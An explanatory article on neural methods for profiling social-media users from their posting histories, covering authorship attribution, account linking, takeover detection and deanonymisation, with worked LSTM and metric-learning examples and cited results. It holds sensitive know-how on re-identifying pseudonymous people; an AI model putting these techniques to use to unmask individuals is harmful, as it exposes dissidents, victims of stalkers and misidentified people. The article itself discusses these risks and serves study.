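# Profiling Social-Media Users from Their Posting Histories: Neural Sequence Models, Surveillance and Deanonymisation

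## What a posting history contains and what can be asked of it

Profiling social-media users from their posting histories means recognising people by what they post and how they post it. A posting history is everything an account has published, in order, with timestamps and other recorded details. Many people are regular enough in their wording, topics, timing and habits that software can learn their behavioural signature, the set of regularities that distinguishes one user from others. Early systems compiled statistics on habits such as the hour of posting. Later ones used neural networks that process posts in sequence, and the newest use large language models, which are very large neural networks trained to predict text. A platform can use this signature to detect that a stranger has taken over an account. A stalker or a police force can use it to work out who runs a pseudonymous account,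 one with a lasting username not publicly linked to a legal name.

The owner of kettle_and_tern, an account invented for this example along with its platform, has never given their name. Here are twelve consecutive posts from the account, with local times.

| No. | Time (March 2026) | App | Kind | Community | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 2, 07:41 | Phone | Post | none | off shift. kettle on. nobody speak to me til noon |
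| 2 | Mon 2, 13:05 | Web | Reply | Birdwatching | thats a dunlin not a sanderling, look at the bill. easy mistake tbf |
| 3 | Tue 3, 07:38 | Phone | Post | none | ferry cancelled again.. third time since sunday |
| 4 | Wed 4, 07:52 | Phone | Repost | Local news | (harbour office notice on the winter timetable) |
| 5 | Thu 5, 14:20 | Web | Post | Birdwatching | 14 redshank off the slipway.. best count since i moved here |
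| 6 | Fri 6, 07:45 | Phone | Reply | Nursing | we get two breaks on a twelve hour night, on paper.. |
| 7 | Sat 7, 13:31 | Web | Reply | Baking | too wet. drop the water and give it another hour tbf |
| 8 | Mon 9, 07:40 | Phone | Post | none | kettle on. ward was chaos.. four admissions before midnight |
| 9 | Tue 10, 13:12 | Web | Reply | Birdwatching | thats the plover i posted in january, same leg flag |
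| 10 | Wed 11, 07:49 | Phone | Repost | Nursing | (union reminder about a pay ballot) |
| 11 | Thu 12, 13:48 | Web | Post | Baking | new sourdough starter is called gerald. gerald is thriving.. |
| 12 | Fri 13, 03:17 | QuickPost | Post | none | Congratulations! I doubled my savings on this platform. Message me today! |

The six phone posts all fall within a quarter of an hour in the morning, and the five web posts all in the early afternoon. The owner types two dots where others type one or three, and leaves out apostrophes. Post 12 was sent at 03:17 from a third app and has capital letters and exclamation marks that appear nowhere in the first eleven.

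### The record behind a post

A program that analyses an account works from records, each a short block of labelled values. Bluesky stores each post as a public record of its text, language and creation time to the millisecond. According to Bluesky's *How it works*, anyone can fetch these records or listen to a single stream that carries the whole network. Reddit's records became standard research material through an archive called Pushshift. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes an archive of 5.6 billion comments and some 652 million submissions, from June 2005 to April 2019. Each comment comes with its text, the username, a timestamp, the subreddit (a topic community) and an identifier for whatever the comment answers.

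X, which was Twitter until 2023, gives outside developers more fields. Its *Data Dictionary* includes the text, the creation time, the account replied to, any post quoted or reposted, the community, the detected language and a location if the user attached one. X removed the field for the posting app on 20 December 2022 and added the community field on 22 November 2024, according to its *Changelog*. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, a post's record can still include the app. None of these platforms supplies the time, app, kind, community and text of a post together, so the kettle_and_tern example uses an invented platform.

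The loss of the app field matters because older research relied on it. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes COMPA, a detector of hijacked accounts built and tested on Twitter and Facebook data. COMPA profiles seven habits: the hour of posting, the app, the language, the topic, the websites linked to, the people addressed, and whether those people are close by. An outsider repeating the work on X today would have to leave out the app. X itself presumably would not, since a platform holds more data about its users than it shares with developers.

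Platforms also change what they show to ordinary readers. Since November 2025, X's "About this account" panel has displayed the country where an account is based, the date it joined and its username changes. Axios (2025) reported that an account with over 50,000 followers, an American flag in its name and a stream of pro-Trump posts appeared to be based in Nigeria. The panel also shows the country of people with good reason to hide it, and Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns of privacy violations and of governments pursuing critics abroad.

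Researchers must choose which parts of a record to give a neural network. *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users* (Andrews and Bishop, 2019) reduced each post to the hour of the day, the text, and a context. On Reddit the context was the subreddit, and on Twitter it was a flag separating original posts from reposts. Post 5 would become "14", the words about redshank, and "Birdwatching". Andrews and Bishop kept only the first 32 word fragments of each text and grouped together all subreddits outside the 2,048 most popular, so a small birdwatching forum would have counted only as "other".

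### Six questions

Researchers and investigators put six main questions to data of this kind.

- Authorship attribution is choosing which of several candidate authors wrote a text. An unsigned note about redshank appears on a bird club's website: which of five members, kettle_and_tern's owner among them, wrote it?
- Authorship verification is deciding whether two texts have the same author. Did the person who counted the redshank also name the sourdough starter?
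- Account linking is finding which accounts belong to the same person. Does the owner also run a baking account on another site?
- Attribute inference is deducing undisclosed facts about a person from what the person posts. The owner probably nurses on night shifts and lives near a ferry.
- Takeover detection is deciding whether an outsider has gained control of a genuine user's account. Did the owner send post 12?
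- Deanonymisation, or re-identification, is connecting a pseudonymous account or text to a real identity. What is the nurse's name?

Several of the other tasks rely on verification. Account linking repeats it across a candidate pool, the set of accounts or people among which a system looks for a match, and takeover detection compares a new post with the account's earlier ones. Attribution is harder than it looks because its textbook form assumes that the true author is among the candidates. Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, which covers the literature up to September 2026, points out that this assumption often fails in historical, forensic and web-scale cases. Some systems can therefore answer "none of the candidates" or give no answer.

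A single inferred attribute rarely identifies anyone. Thousands of people work as night nurses, and Andrews and Bishop note that traits such as gender or political leaning are not enough to pick out particular users. A combination of attributes can identify many people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. It describes deanonymisation as two steps, profiling an unknown person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. The profile does not have to come from prose. The Netflix Prize attack matched anonymous film ratings to public IMDb profiles. The search can also start from a named person and look for their hidden account, as a stalker would.

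### Anonymous and pseudonymous

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper et al., 2013), written for the engineers of internet standards, defines anonymity more strictly than everyday usage does. A person is anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out from a set of other people, called the anonymity set. A person is pseudonymous when they are identified by an assumed name unrelated to their own. People would commonly call kettle_and_tern an anonymous account. Under these definitions, its owner is pseudonymous for as long as the username lasts. Whether the owner is also anonymous depends on how many people the posts still fit, and that number falls with each revealing post.

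If the same person had left the same twelve messages on a board without usernames, the advice about wet dough could have come from any baker, and a reader would have no easy way to tell that this baker was also a nurse who counts waders. A username links the messages. It also gives its owner a reputation and some friends, so few people would want to give it up. Owners have relied on practical obscurity, the protection that scattered public information has because gathering it takes too much effort. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have now made that effort small.

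### Turning posts into comparable numbers

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. Andrews and Bishop ran 200,000 rounds of this. Posting histories suit training unusually well because every post is already labelled with an account name. Andrews and Bishop used that name as a stand-in for the author and accepted that a few labels would be wrong, since one person may run several accounts and several people may share one.

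Their network takes an episode, a short run of consecutive posts by one account treated as a single sample of its behaviour, and outputs a list of 512 numbers. Such a list is called a user embedding, and it is computed so that users who behave alike get similar lists. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name.

If each list had three numbers instead of 512, posts 1 to 5 might give (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), posts 6 to 11 might give (0.7, 0.2, 0.5), and a stranger's football account might give (−0.3, 0.9, 0.1). Cosine similarity, a standard formula, compares the directions of two lists and gives a score between −1 and 1. The two halves of kettle_and_tern's history score 0.99 against each other, while the first half scores −0.11 against the football account. An analyst then picks a threshold and treats any pair that scores above it as the same person.

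This score can be used for protection or surveillance, depending on which posts are compared. If a platform compares the newest posts from kettle_and_tern with older ones, a low score suggests that someone else is using the account, and the platform can lock it. If anyone compares kettle_and_tern with other accounts, a high score suggests that the owner has a second one. Andrews and Bishop had moderation in mind, such as finding banned users who return under a new name, but they called the model a double-edged sword because it could also expose dissidents and activists with legitimate reasons to stay anonymous. They published their code, noting that others could build similar tools for such purposes and keep them private.

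Finding a second account is harder than detecting a takeover. A takeover check compares an account with its own past, while a search for a second account compares it with everybody in the pool, and each extra candidate adds another chance of a coincidental resemblance. A signature too coarse to find the owner among a million accounts may still be good enough to catch post 12, which departs from the old pattern in hour, app and topic at once. The amount of history also matters. Egele and colleagues found that fewer than ten messages usually have too little variety for a profile, and kettle_and_tern's first eleven posts are just above that minimum. Andrews and Bishop used sixteen posts per episode in their main tests.

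### How often the answer is right

Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of findable cases that it finds. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 accounts have been hijacked. A detector flags 90 of the hijacked accounts and 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Its recall is 90%. Its precision is 90 out of 189, a little under 48%, so more than half of its alarms are false even though it wrongly flags only one genuine account in a hundred.

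Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being sought is among the cases examined. If outsiders had hijacked only 10 of the 10,000 accounts, the same detector would catch 9 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would fall to roughly 8%.

An analyst can raise the threshold so that the system answers only when the score is very high, which increases precision but lowers recall. Researchers therefore often report the two together, as in "recall at 90% precision", which is the share of true matches a system finds when its threshold is set so that nine in ten of its answers are right. Lermen and colleagues report their results in this form. In most of their experiments they also assume the best case for the attacker, in which every account has a true match in the pool, and they vary that assumption in a separate analysis. A real investigator can't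 rely on it. The owner of kettle_and_tern may have no second account, in which case every match a system returns is wrong.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on the question. A false takeover alarm may make the owner reset a password, whereas a false deanonymisation links the account and its posts to another nurse. Cooper et al. call this misattribution and list it among the threats to privacy because it can damage the misidentified person's reputation or finances.

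## How recurrent and bidirectional networks read a stream of posts

A recurrent network (RNN) is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. A posting history is a sequence of posts, each of which is a sequence of words. In the classic design, a word-level recurrent pass turns the words of each post into a vector (a list of numbers), and a post-level pass then reads these vectors in date order to build a user embedding.

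### From words to a user vector

Before a network can process posts, a program has to convert their words into numbers. Wei and Nguyen (2020), in *Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks*, used ready-made GloVe vectors, which were built from 2 billion tweets and represent each of 1.2 million words as 200 numbers. GloVe bases these vectors on which words occur together, so the vector for "plover" should be closer to the one for "dunlin" than to the one for "dough". Wei and Nguyen replaced every hashtag, mention and link with a placeholder and gave all words outside the vocabulary one shared vector. That probably does little harm for detecting bots, but it would matter more for recognising a person, because a private nickname and a habitual misspelling would both get the same vector.

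The word-level pass goes through the post from left to right. At each word it computes:

> hₜ = g(U xₜ + W hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the vector of word number t. The hidden state hₜ is the running summary after that word, and hₜ₋₁ is the summary one word earlier. The summary starts as all zeros. U and W are grids of weights, which are numbers set during training. U determines how the new word enters the summary, and W determines how much of the old summary carries over. The function g maps its input into a fixed range; a common choice is tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. U and W stay the same at every step, so one network can handle a post of any length. The state after the last word can serve as the post vector.

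The post-level pass uses the same formula with its own weights. Here xₜ is the vector of post t, and hₜ summarises the account up to that post. For classification, a last layer computes softmax(V h), where V is another grid of weights and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

### Three posts through a one-number network

Real hidden states hold hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with one. Let U be 1, W be 0.5 and g be tanh. Suppose the word-level pass has reduced each post to a single number, positive for chat and negative for sales talk. The numbers in a real network may not have such clear meanings. The table covers the last two posts that the owner of kettle_and_tern wrote, then the advertisement posted at 03:17.

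| Post | Input xₜ | Calculation | State hₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, the plover | 0.4 | tanh(0.4 + 0.5 × 0) | 0.38 |
| 11, the sourdough | 0.5 | tanh(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38) | 0.60 |
| 12, the advertisement | −1.5 | tanh(−1.5 + 0.5 × 0.60) | −0.83 |

An ordinary third post, with an input of 0.45, would have moved the state from 0.60 to 0.64. The advertisement moves it to −0.83 instead, and a program that compared each state with the previous one would flag the drop.

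Suppose the owner then recovers the account and writes three ordinary posts, each with an input of 0.45. The state goes to 0.03, then 0.44, then 0.58. It would settle at 0.65 if such posts continued, so little of the intruder's effect remains after three. The latest posts dominate the final state, which makes it a poor summary of a whole account.

Designers get round this by combining the states from every post. Averaging them is the simplest way, called mean pooling. The average of 0.38, 0.60 and −0.83 is 0.05, which describes neither the owner nor the spammer. Attention computes a weight αₜ for each post, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

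> u = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃

With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the user vector u is −0.57, which clearly reflects the odd post. Training determines which posts get the large weights. A network trained to catch spam should learn to give large weights to posts like the twelfth, while one trained to describe the owner should learn to give them weights near zero.

### Gates that keep a memory alive

The fading does more harm during training. To adjust the weights, the training program works out how a small change at each step would have altered the final error. For an early post, that calculation runs back through every later one, and each step multiplies the result by W and by the slope of tanh, which is never more than 1. In the example, each step at least halves the result, so less than a millionth is left after twenty posts, which gives almost no guidance about what to remember from that far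 back. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If each step multiplied the result by 1.5 instead, it would grow more than 3,000-fold over twenty posts, which is the exploding gradient problem.

According to *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), when the state has many numbers, gradients vanish if the largest singular value of W is below 1/γ. The largest singular value is the most that W can stretch any vector, and γ is the steepest slope of the squashing function. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio dealt with exploding gradients by capping their size, which is called clipping. Clipping can't restore a gradient that has vanished, so they proposed a separate soft constraint during training for vanishing gradients.

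The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, changes the architecture instead. It adds a second list of numbers, the memory cell, and gates that control what goes into the cell, what stays there and what comes out. Wei and Nguyen used this version:

| Part | Equation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(U₁xₜ + W₁hₜ₋₁ + V₁cₜ₋₁) | How much of the new item enters the cell |
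| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(U₂xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + V₂cₜ₋₁) | How much of the old cell stays |
| Memory cell | cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜ tanh(U₃xₜ + W₃hₜ₋₁) | Old material plus new |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(U₄xₜ + W₄hₜ₋₁ + V₄cₜ) | How much of the cell shows in the state |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ) | What the next step receives |

The symbols xₜ and hₜ are defined as before, and cₜ is the memory cell. The logistic function σ gives a value between 0 and 1, so a gate controls how much of each number passes through. Where a gate is written next to another list, as in fₜcₜ₋₁, the network multiplies the two number by number. Each numbered U, W and V is a separate grid of weights. The V terms let the gates use the cell's contents, but many LSTMs omit them.

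The old cell state passes to the new one through the forget gate alone, without being multiplied by W or put through a tanh. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the original remedy for vanishing gradients was a link of fixed weight 1 from each step to the next. The forget gate replaces that link in the equations above. If the gate stays at 0.98, about two thirds of a memory remains after twenty posts.

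### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, runs one LSTM from the start of the sequence to the end and another from the end to the start, each with its own weights, and joins their two states at every item. To illustrate, the one-number network can run backwards over the same three posts with the same weights. Its state is −0.91 after the advertisement, 0.05 after the sourdough post and 0.40 after the plover post. The sourdough post then has two numbers, 0.60 from the forward pass and 0.05 from the backward pass. The 0.05 depends partly on the advertisement, which appeared after the owner wrote the sourdough post.

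The backward pass is useful for analysing a stored history. An investigator dating an account takeover months later may find one stray link in February and a run of advertisements in March, and the advertisements change how the link should be read. A live alarm has no later posts to use, so the newest post's backward state reflects that post alone. The platform could wait for more posts, but the scam would stay up in the meantime. Each new post also changes the backward state of every earlier one, so the program has to repeat the backward pass over the whole window, whereas the forward pass needs only one new step.

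A network can read the words inside a post in both directions without delay, because the platform receives the whole post at once. Across a stream of posts, a network working live can read only what the person has already posted. Cui, Agrawal and Ramnath (2019) worked under this constraint in *Tweets Can Tell*. They wanted to identify what a person was doing at the moment of tweeting, such as dining or travelling, so they gave their networks only the person's earlier tweets as context.

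### Sorting accounts into kinds

Wei and Nguyen used a BiLSTM to separate automated Twitter accounts from people. From the public cresci-2017 dataset, they took 3,474 human accounts with 8.4 million tweets and 1,455 bots with 3 million. Of the bots, 991 retweeted an Italian political candidate and 464 advertised products on Amazon. Word vectors passed through three stacked BiLSTM layers of 200 units each, and a softmax layer gave the probability that the source was a bot. The network used only the text of the tweets, without timestamps, profiles or follower lists, while the earlier detectors in the comparison used between six and more than a thousand hand-designed measurements.

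Each test mixed one group of bots with an equal number of human accounts. The table compares the BiLSTM with human judges and with "digital DNA", a method from Cresci and colleagues that writes each account's actions as a string of letters and looks for accounts that share long sequences of letters.

| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political retweeters | BiLSTM | 0.940 | 0.976 |
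| | Digital DNA | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| | Human judges | 0.267 | 0.080 |
| Amazon advertisers | BiLSTM | 0.933 | 0.919 |
| | Digital DNA | 1.000 | 0.858 |
| | Human judges | 0.647 | 0.509 |

These scores overstate how well the BiLSTM would work in practice. Half the accounts in each test were bots, whereas Twitter said that bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from. If 5% of accounts were bots and the error rates from the first test held, precision would fall to about 44%. Wei and Nguyen also don't say which accounts they trained on, and their two tests together use all 1,455 bots. If the training data included some of those accounts, the scores are too high.

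Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that a single yes/no question separates people from bots in cresci-2017 with 98% accuracy. One such question is whether the account has tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from a project that detected natural disasters through Twitter, and all of them had used the word. A network that reads words could easily have learned this quirk of how the data was collected.

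In *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) re-ran 35 detectors on nine collections. Their version of the BiLSTM was 89.3% accurate on cresci-2017, 71.3% on a 2020 collection and 70.2% on their own collection of a million users. The most accurate detector on their collection, at 79.7%, also used the network of who follows whom. Feng and colleagues note that newer bots dilute their spam with tweets stolen from real people, which is a problem for any method that uses only text.

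In *FacTweet*, Ghanem, Ponzetto and Rosso (2019) applied recurrence across posts to distinguish accounts that spread false news from reliable ones. They suspected that a misleading account's tweets follow a hidden pattern from one to the next. Their data included 171 news accounts and about 523,000 tweets. Other researchers had labelled 96 of the accounts as propaganda, 36 as clickbait, 7 as hoaxes and 32 as real news.

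FacTweet sorts each timeline by date and cuts it into chunks, the episodes of the previous section. Twenty tweets per chunk worked best. It represents each tweet as the average of its word vectors plus counts of emotional, moral and opinionated words and of stylistic details such as question marks. An LSTM processes each chunk's tweet vectors in order, rather than the individual words, then attention weights the resulting states and a softmax layer picks one of the four labels. The account gets the label that most of its chunks received.

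FacTweet reached an accuracy of 0.74 and a macro-F1 of 0.565. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it equally over the four labels, so the seven hoax accounts count for as much as the 96 propaganda ones. Always guessing "propaganda" gave an accuracy of 0.56 and a macro-F1 of 0.18. Treating tweets one at a time gave 0.65 and 0.351, so grouping them helped a great deal. The recurrence did very little. Logistic regression, a weighted sum with no memory, scored 0.737 and 0.559 on the same chunks, and the difference in accuracy amounts to about one account.

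### From kinds of account to individuals

Both systems sort accounts into a few kinds. A bot detector does best when it discards the differences between bots, since all of them should get the same label. A network that recognises individuals has to keep those differences. Its training labels are account names, and its last layer needs one output per account instead of two or four. Researchers should test a bot detector on accounts that were not in its training data, but they have to test an author classifier on new posts by authors who were.

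*Author2Vec* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) passed post vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model, through a bidirectional GRU, a gated recurrent unit with fewer weights than an LSTM. A further layer produced a user vector of 768 numbers, from which a classifier was trained to predict who wrote a batch of posts. In a test on 40 held-back posts from each of 3,000 Reddit users, the network ranked the right author first 74% of the time and in its top five 91% of the time. Random guessing would pick the right author about once in 3,000 tries.

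A classifier like this can only choose among the accounts it was trained on. Wu and colleagues therefore removed the last layers after training and kept the part that produces the user vector, which works for anyone who has posted. An analyst could then compare the vectors of two accounts outside the training data. However, the training did not directly reward the network for placing two accounts of the same unfamiliar person close together, and 3,000 candidates is few compared with a whole platform.

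### Where these networks break down

The word-level pass fails on very short posts because its summary can't include information missing from the words. Cui and colleagues give the example of a tweet sent from an airport in which the writer asks whether a friend is ready and adds that they aren't so sure themselves, with nothing to suggest travel. Adding the hour of posting, the part of speech of each word and a few earlier tweets cut the error rate by 12% compared with networks that used only the text. Wu and colleagues discarded posts under 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that BERT works with. That rule would remove most of kettle_and_tern's posts, since the account's owner never wrote more than thirteen words at a time.

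Even LSTMs have trouble with long histories. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that an LSTM trained to predict text made effective use of about 200 tokens of context and was sensitive to word order only in the nearer part. That is about fifteen posts of the length kettle_and_tern's owner writes. This is a good argument for two levels, since the post-level pass takes one step per post, however long the post is. Some accounts are too long even for this. In *It's Just a Matter of Time*, Bucur, Cosma and colleagues (2023) found Reddit users with more than 50,000 posts, and their program classified each user by a majority vote over ten samples.

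A plain post-level pass also treats all gaps between posts alike. Post 12 came thirteen and a half hours after post 11, and post 8 came almost two days after post 7, but the formula takes one step in each case. Time-aware LSTMs feed the elapsed time into the memory cell. Bucur and colleagues object that these models need extra gates and hand-designed time measurements, and that they are slow because each step can begin only after the previous one has finished. Partly for that reason, researchers have since compared recurrent and attention-based encoders for identifying users.

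The order of a user's posts may carry little information. Cui and colleagues compared three ways of giving an LSTM a user's five previous tweets. The version that ran a second LSTM over the tweets in date order did worst, although it was designed for histories. They concluded that people's tweets may not form a sequence in which each depends on the last.

Bucur and colleagues used a transformer, a network that relates all the posts to each other at once through attention, to identify Twitter and Reddit users who had mentioned a diagnosis of depression. One version received consecutive posts with their timing, and the other received a random handful in no order. The timed version scored slightly higher on Twitter, with an F1 of 0.931 against 0.927, but the unordered version did better on Reddit, with 0.902 against 0.869. The unordered version also sampled the whole history instead of one stretch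 of it, which may explain part of the Reddit gap. *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) argues for ignoring order because most posts are uninformative for a given question, and attention can pick out the few that matter wherever they occur.

*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict which Reddit users will go on to post in a mental-health community, and how soon. Each score is the chance that a model ranks two users correctly, with 0.5 for guessing. In predicting who would post, an LSTM that read up to 100 posts in order scored 0.790, against 0.758 for a simpler model that averaged the same kind of post vectors. The improvement could come from the order of the posts, as Ahmed and colleagues conclude, or from the number of posts, which the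 LSTM's input revealed because shorter histories were padded with zeros. Measures of activity such as posting volume scored 0.797 without any text. Running the LSTM on the same posts in shuffled order would show which explanation is right. In predicting how soon users would post, the LSTM scored 0.667, while a plain count of words scored 0.698.

Order may matter even less for recognising a person. The two dots, the missing apostrophes and the mixture of waders, wards and bread would still be there if kettle_and_tern's posts were shuffled. Order does matter for detecting change, which is one reason researchers have built takeover detectors on LSTMs. If the twelve posts were shuffled and their dates removed, the advertisement would still look strange, but nobody could tell whether an outsider had just taken over the account or the owner had once posted something odd and then gone back to writing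 about birds.

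## Training a vector that identifies a user

An author classifier like the one Wu and colleagues built can identify only users in its training data. If the owner of kettle_and_tern opened the account after training ended, the classifier would attribute even very distinctive posts to the wrong user, because softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the users it was trained on.

Its developers could extend the list and train again, but new users keep arriving. Andrews and Bishop trained on 120,601 Reddit users who each wrote between 100 and 500 comments in August 2016. They selected 111,396 test users from September by the same rule, and 42,121 of them were not in the August data. A list fixed in August would have missed more than a third of the test users.

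Metric learning trains a network to map samples to vectors so that samples from the same source are close together and samples from different sources are far apart. An analyst then needs only the distance between two accounts' vectors to compare them. The method does not require a fixed list of users, because the network can compute a vector for a new account as easily as for one in the training data.

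*NBC-Softmax* (Kulatilleke, Chandra and Portmann, 2022) explains why vectors taken from an ordinary classifier, like those of Wu and colleagues, may work poorly for users who were not in the training data. The classifier only has to keep each training user's episodes on the correct side of the boundaries with other users, so one user's episodes can be widely scattered and still all be labelled correctly. Two episodes by a new user may then be as far apart as episodes by different users. To recognise new users, the model has to place each user's episodes close together as well as far from other users' episodes.

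### From sixteen posts to 512 numbers

Andrews and Bishop's network first processes each post separately, splitting the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 65,536 built from the training posts. It gives each piece a list of 256 numbers. Word pieces preserve the private nicknames and habitual misspellings that Wei and Nguyen's whole-word vocabulary lost, because each nickname or misspelling breaks into its own pieces.

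Pattern detectors then slide along the text, each responding to two, three, four or five neighbouring pieces at a time, an operation called convolution. The network has 256 detectors for each width and keeps only the strongest response of each one, so every post yields 1,024 numbers whatever its length. A detector for double full stops would respond to five of kettle_and_tern's first eleven posts. The network also looks up a row of trained numbers for the hour and another for the subreddit, and joins both with the text's numbers into one vector for the post.

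Self-attention then replaces each of the sixteen post vectors with a weighted sum of all sixteen, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. The network does this twice and averages the sixteen results after each round. A small final network turns the two averages into the user embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. The whole encoder has about 20 million parameters.

The program draws each user's training episodes from random points in the month, which pushes the network to learn the user's lasting habits. One episode from kettle_and_tern might be entirely about waders and another entirely about bread, but both have the same label. The network can give them similar vectors only by relying on something they share. Andrews and Bishop expected unusual words, misspellings and patterns of activity to outlast topics and moods.

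Using account names as labels avoids manual annotation but causes a problem for account linking. If one person runs two accounts, training treats them as two people and pushes their vectors apart, although a moderator would want them close together. Andrews and Bishop pointed to evidence that neural networks tolerate some wrong labels.

### A margin that tightens each cluster

During training, Andrews and Bishop did keep a list of users, and they discarded it afterwards. They compared two ways of using it. The softmax loss is the ordinary classifier's:

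> p(y) = exp(w_y · z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z)

Here z is the episode's vector, wⱼ is the row of weights for user j, and y is the true author. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The loss is −log p(y), which is close to zero when the network gives the true author a probability near 1.

The angular-margin loss, which Andrews and Bishop took from face recognition, first scales every vector and every row to length 1. Each row then acts as the centre of one user's cluster, and the product of an episode and a centre is the cosine of the angle θ between them. Before applying softmax, the program adds a margin m to the angle between the episode and its own user's centre, and multiplies all the cosines by a constant s:

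> p(y) = exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / [exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σⱼ≠y exp(s cos θⱼ)]

Andrews and Bishop set m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and s to 64. Suppose an episode has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own user's centre and 0.5 with that of one other user.

| Step | Without the margin | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Angle to own centre | 0.64 | 0.64 + 0.5 = 1.14 |
| Cosine of that angle | 0.80 | 0.41 |
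| Multiplied by 64 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| Rival's cosine multiplied by 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Probability for the right user | almost 1 | 0.004 |

Without the margin, the loss is almost zero, so training leaves the episode's vector where it is. Adding the margin puts the right user's score far below the rival's, and the resulting large loss moves the vector towards the right user's centre. The two scores are equal only when the episode's cosine with that centre, before the margin is applied, reaches about 0.85, and at 0.95 the right user's score is much higher. Training does this to all of a user's episodes, so their vectors end up close together. After training, the program discards the margin and the centres and compares episodes by cosine similarity alone.

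### Finding one user among 111,396

To test the embedding, Andrews and Bishop picked 25,000 Reddit users at random and took a query episode of sixteen posts by each from the first half of September 2016. They also took a target episode from the second half of the month for each of the 111,396 September users. For each query, the program sorted the targets by similarity and recorded the rank of the same user's target. The table compares the full model with two altered versions and with a convolutional network that Shrestha and colleagues designed in 2017, which reads all sixteen posts as one sequence.

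| Model | Right user first | Right user in top eight | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 44% | 65% | 2 |
| Recurrent encoder instead of attention | 27% | 44% | 17 |
| Softmax loss instead of angular margin | 31% | 49% | 9 |
| Convolutional network of 2017 | 31% | 51% | 8 |

Random guessing would rank the right user first about once in 111,396 tries. The recurrent version had roughly as many parameters as the full model, so size doesn't explain its lower score. Andrews and Bishop had chosen attention because recurrent networks are biased by reading posts in sequence and are prone to vanishing and exploding gradients. The recurrent version's lower score also fits the earlier evidence that the order of posts matters little, although the test compared only one recurrent design with one attention design. The loss function mattered nearly as much as the encoder. With plain softmax,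 the new encoder did no better than the convolutional network.

The test was easier than a real search because every query had exactly one true match, and because that match came from the same account in the same month, when most people are probably still posting in the same communities. Someone who opens a second account to avoid recognition may post in a different month and in different communities.

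Users absent from the training data, whom an ordinary classifier could not have named, were barely harder to find. Andrews and Bishop measured this with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all searches of 1 divided by the right user's position in the results (1 for first place, 0.5 for second). The full model scored 0.52 over all queries and 0.50 when the users were all new to it. The convolutional network scored 0.38 on the same new users.

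### Twitter and Wikipedia

On Twitter, the best version ranked the right user first only 8% of the time among 169,663 targets, and the right user's median rank was 154. Counting three-letter sequences, a far simpler method, got 5%, but with a median rank of 1,622. Every user in this test had been in the training data, which should have helped, but other conditions should have made the task harder. Andrews and Bishop worked from a sample of as little as 1% of all tweets, so their episodes were not runs of consecutive posts. They also matched August episodes to October ones, and a repost flag is much less informative about a person than a subreddit is.

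Andrews and Bishop also tested their Reddit network on Wikipedia, where editors can open a case against someone they suspect of using sockpuppets, which are several accounts run by one person. They took 180 such cases, half of which the community had judged to be the same person, and used 54 for the final test. They kept the network fixed, gave it only text, and trained a small classifier on its output. The classifier was right in 72% of cases. Two versions of BERT, which had been trained largely on Wikipedia articles, reached 65% and 61% after further training. The lead over the better BERT amounts to about four of the 54 pairs. Still, the network was trained only on Reddit and did better than chance on a different site, against people who had often tried to keep their accounts separate.

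### More users, and then text alone

A vector trained only to identify a user can also carry some private information about them. Wu and colleagues trained Author2Vec, which uses the plain classifier, on 10,522 Reddit users and tested its vectors on people outside the training data. For 4,802 people who had posted their gender in a forum for rating selfies, a small classifier on top of the vector predicted gender with an F1 of 0.93, averaged over the two genders by their share of users. Always answering "male" would have been right 85% of the time. The vector also separated 3,000 users whom the researchers had labelled as depressed from 3,000 others with an F1 of 0.72, against 0.68 for the best method based on word counts.

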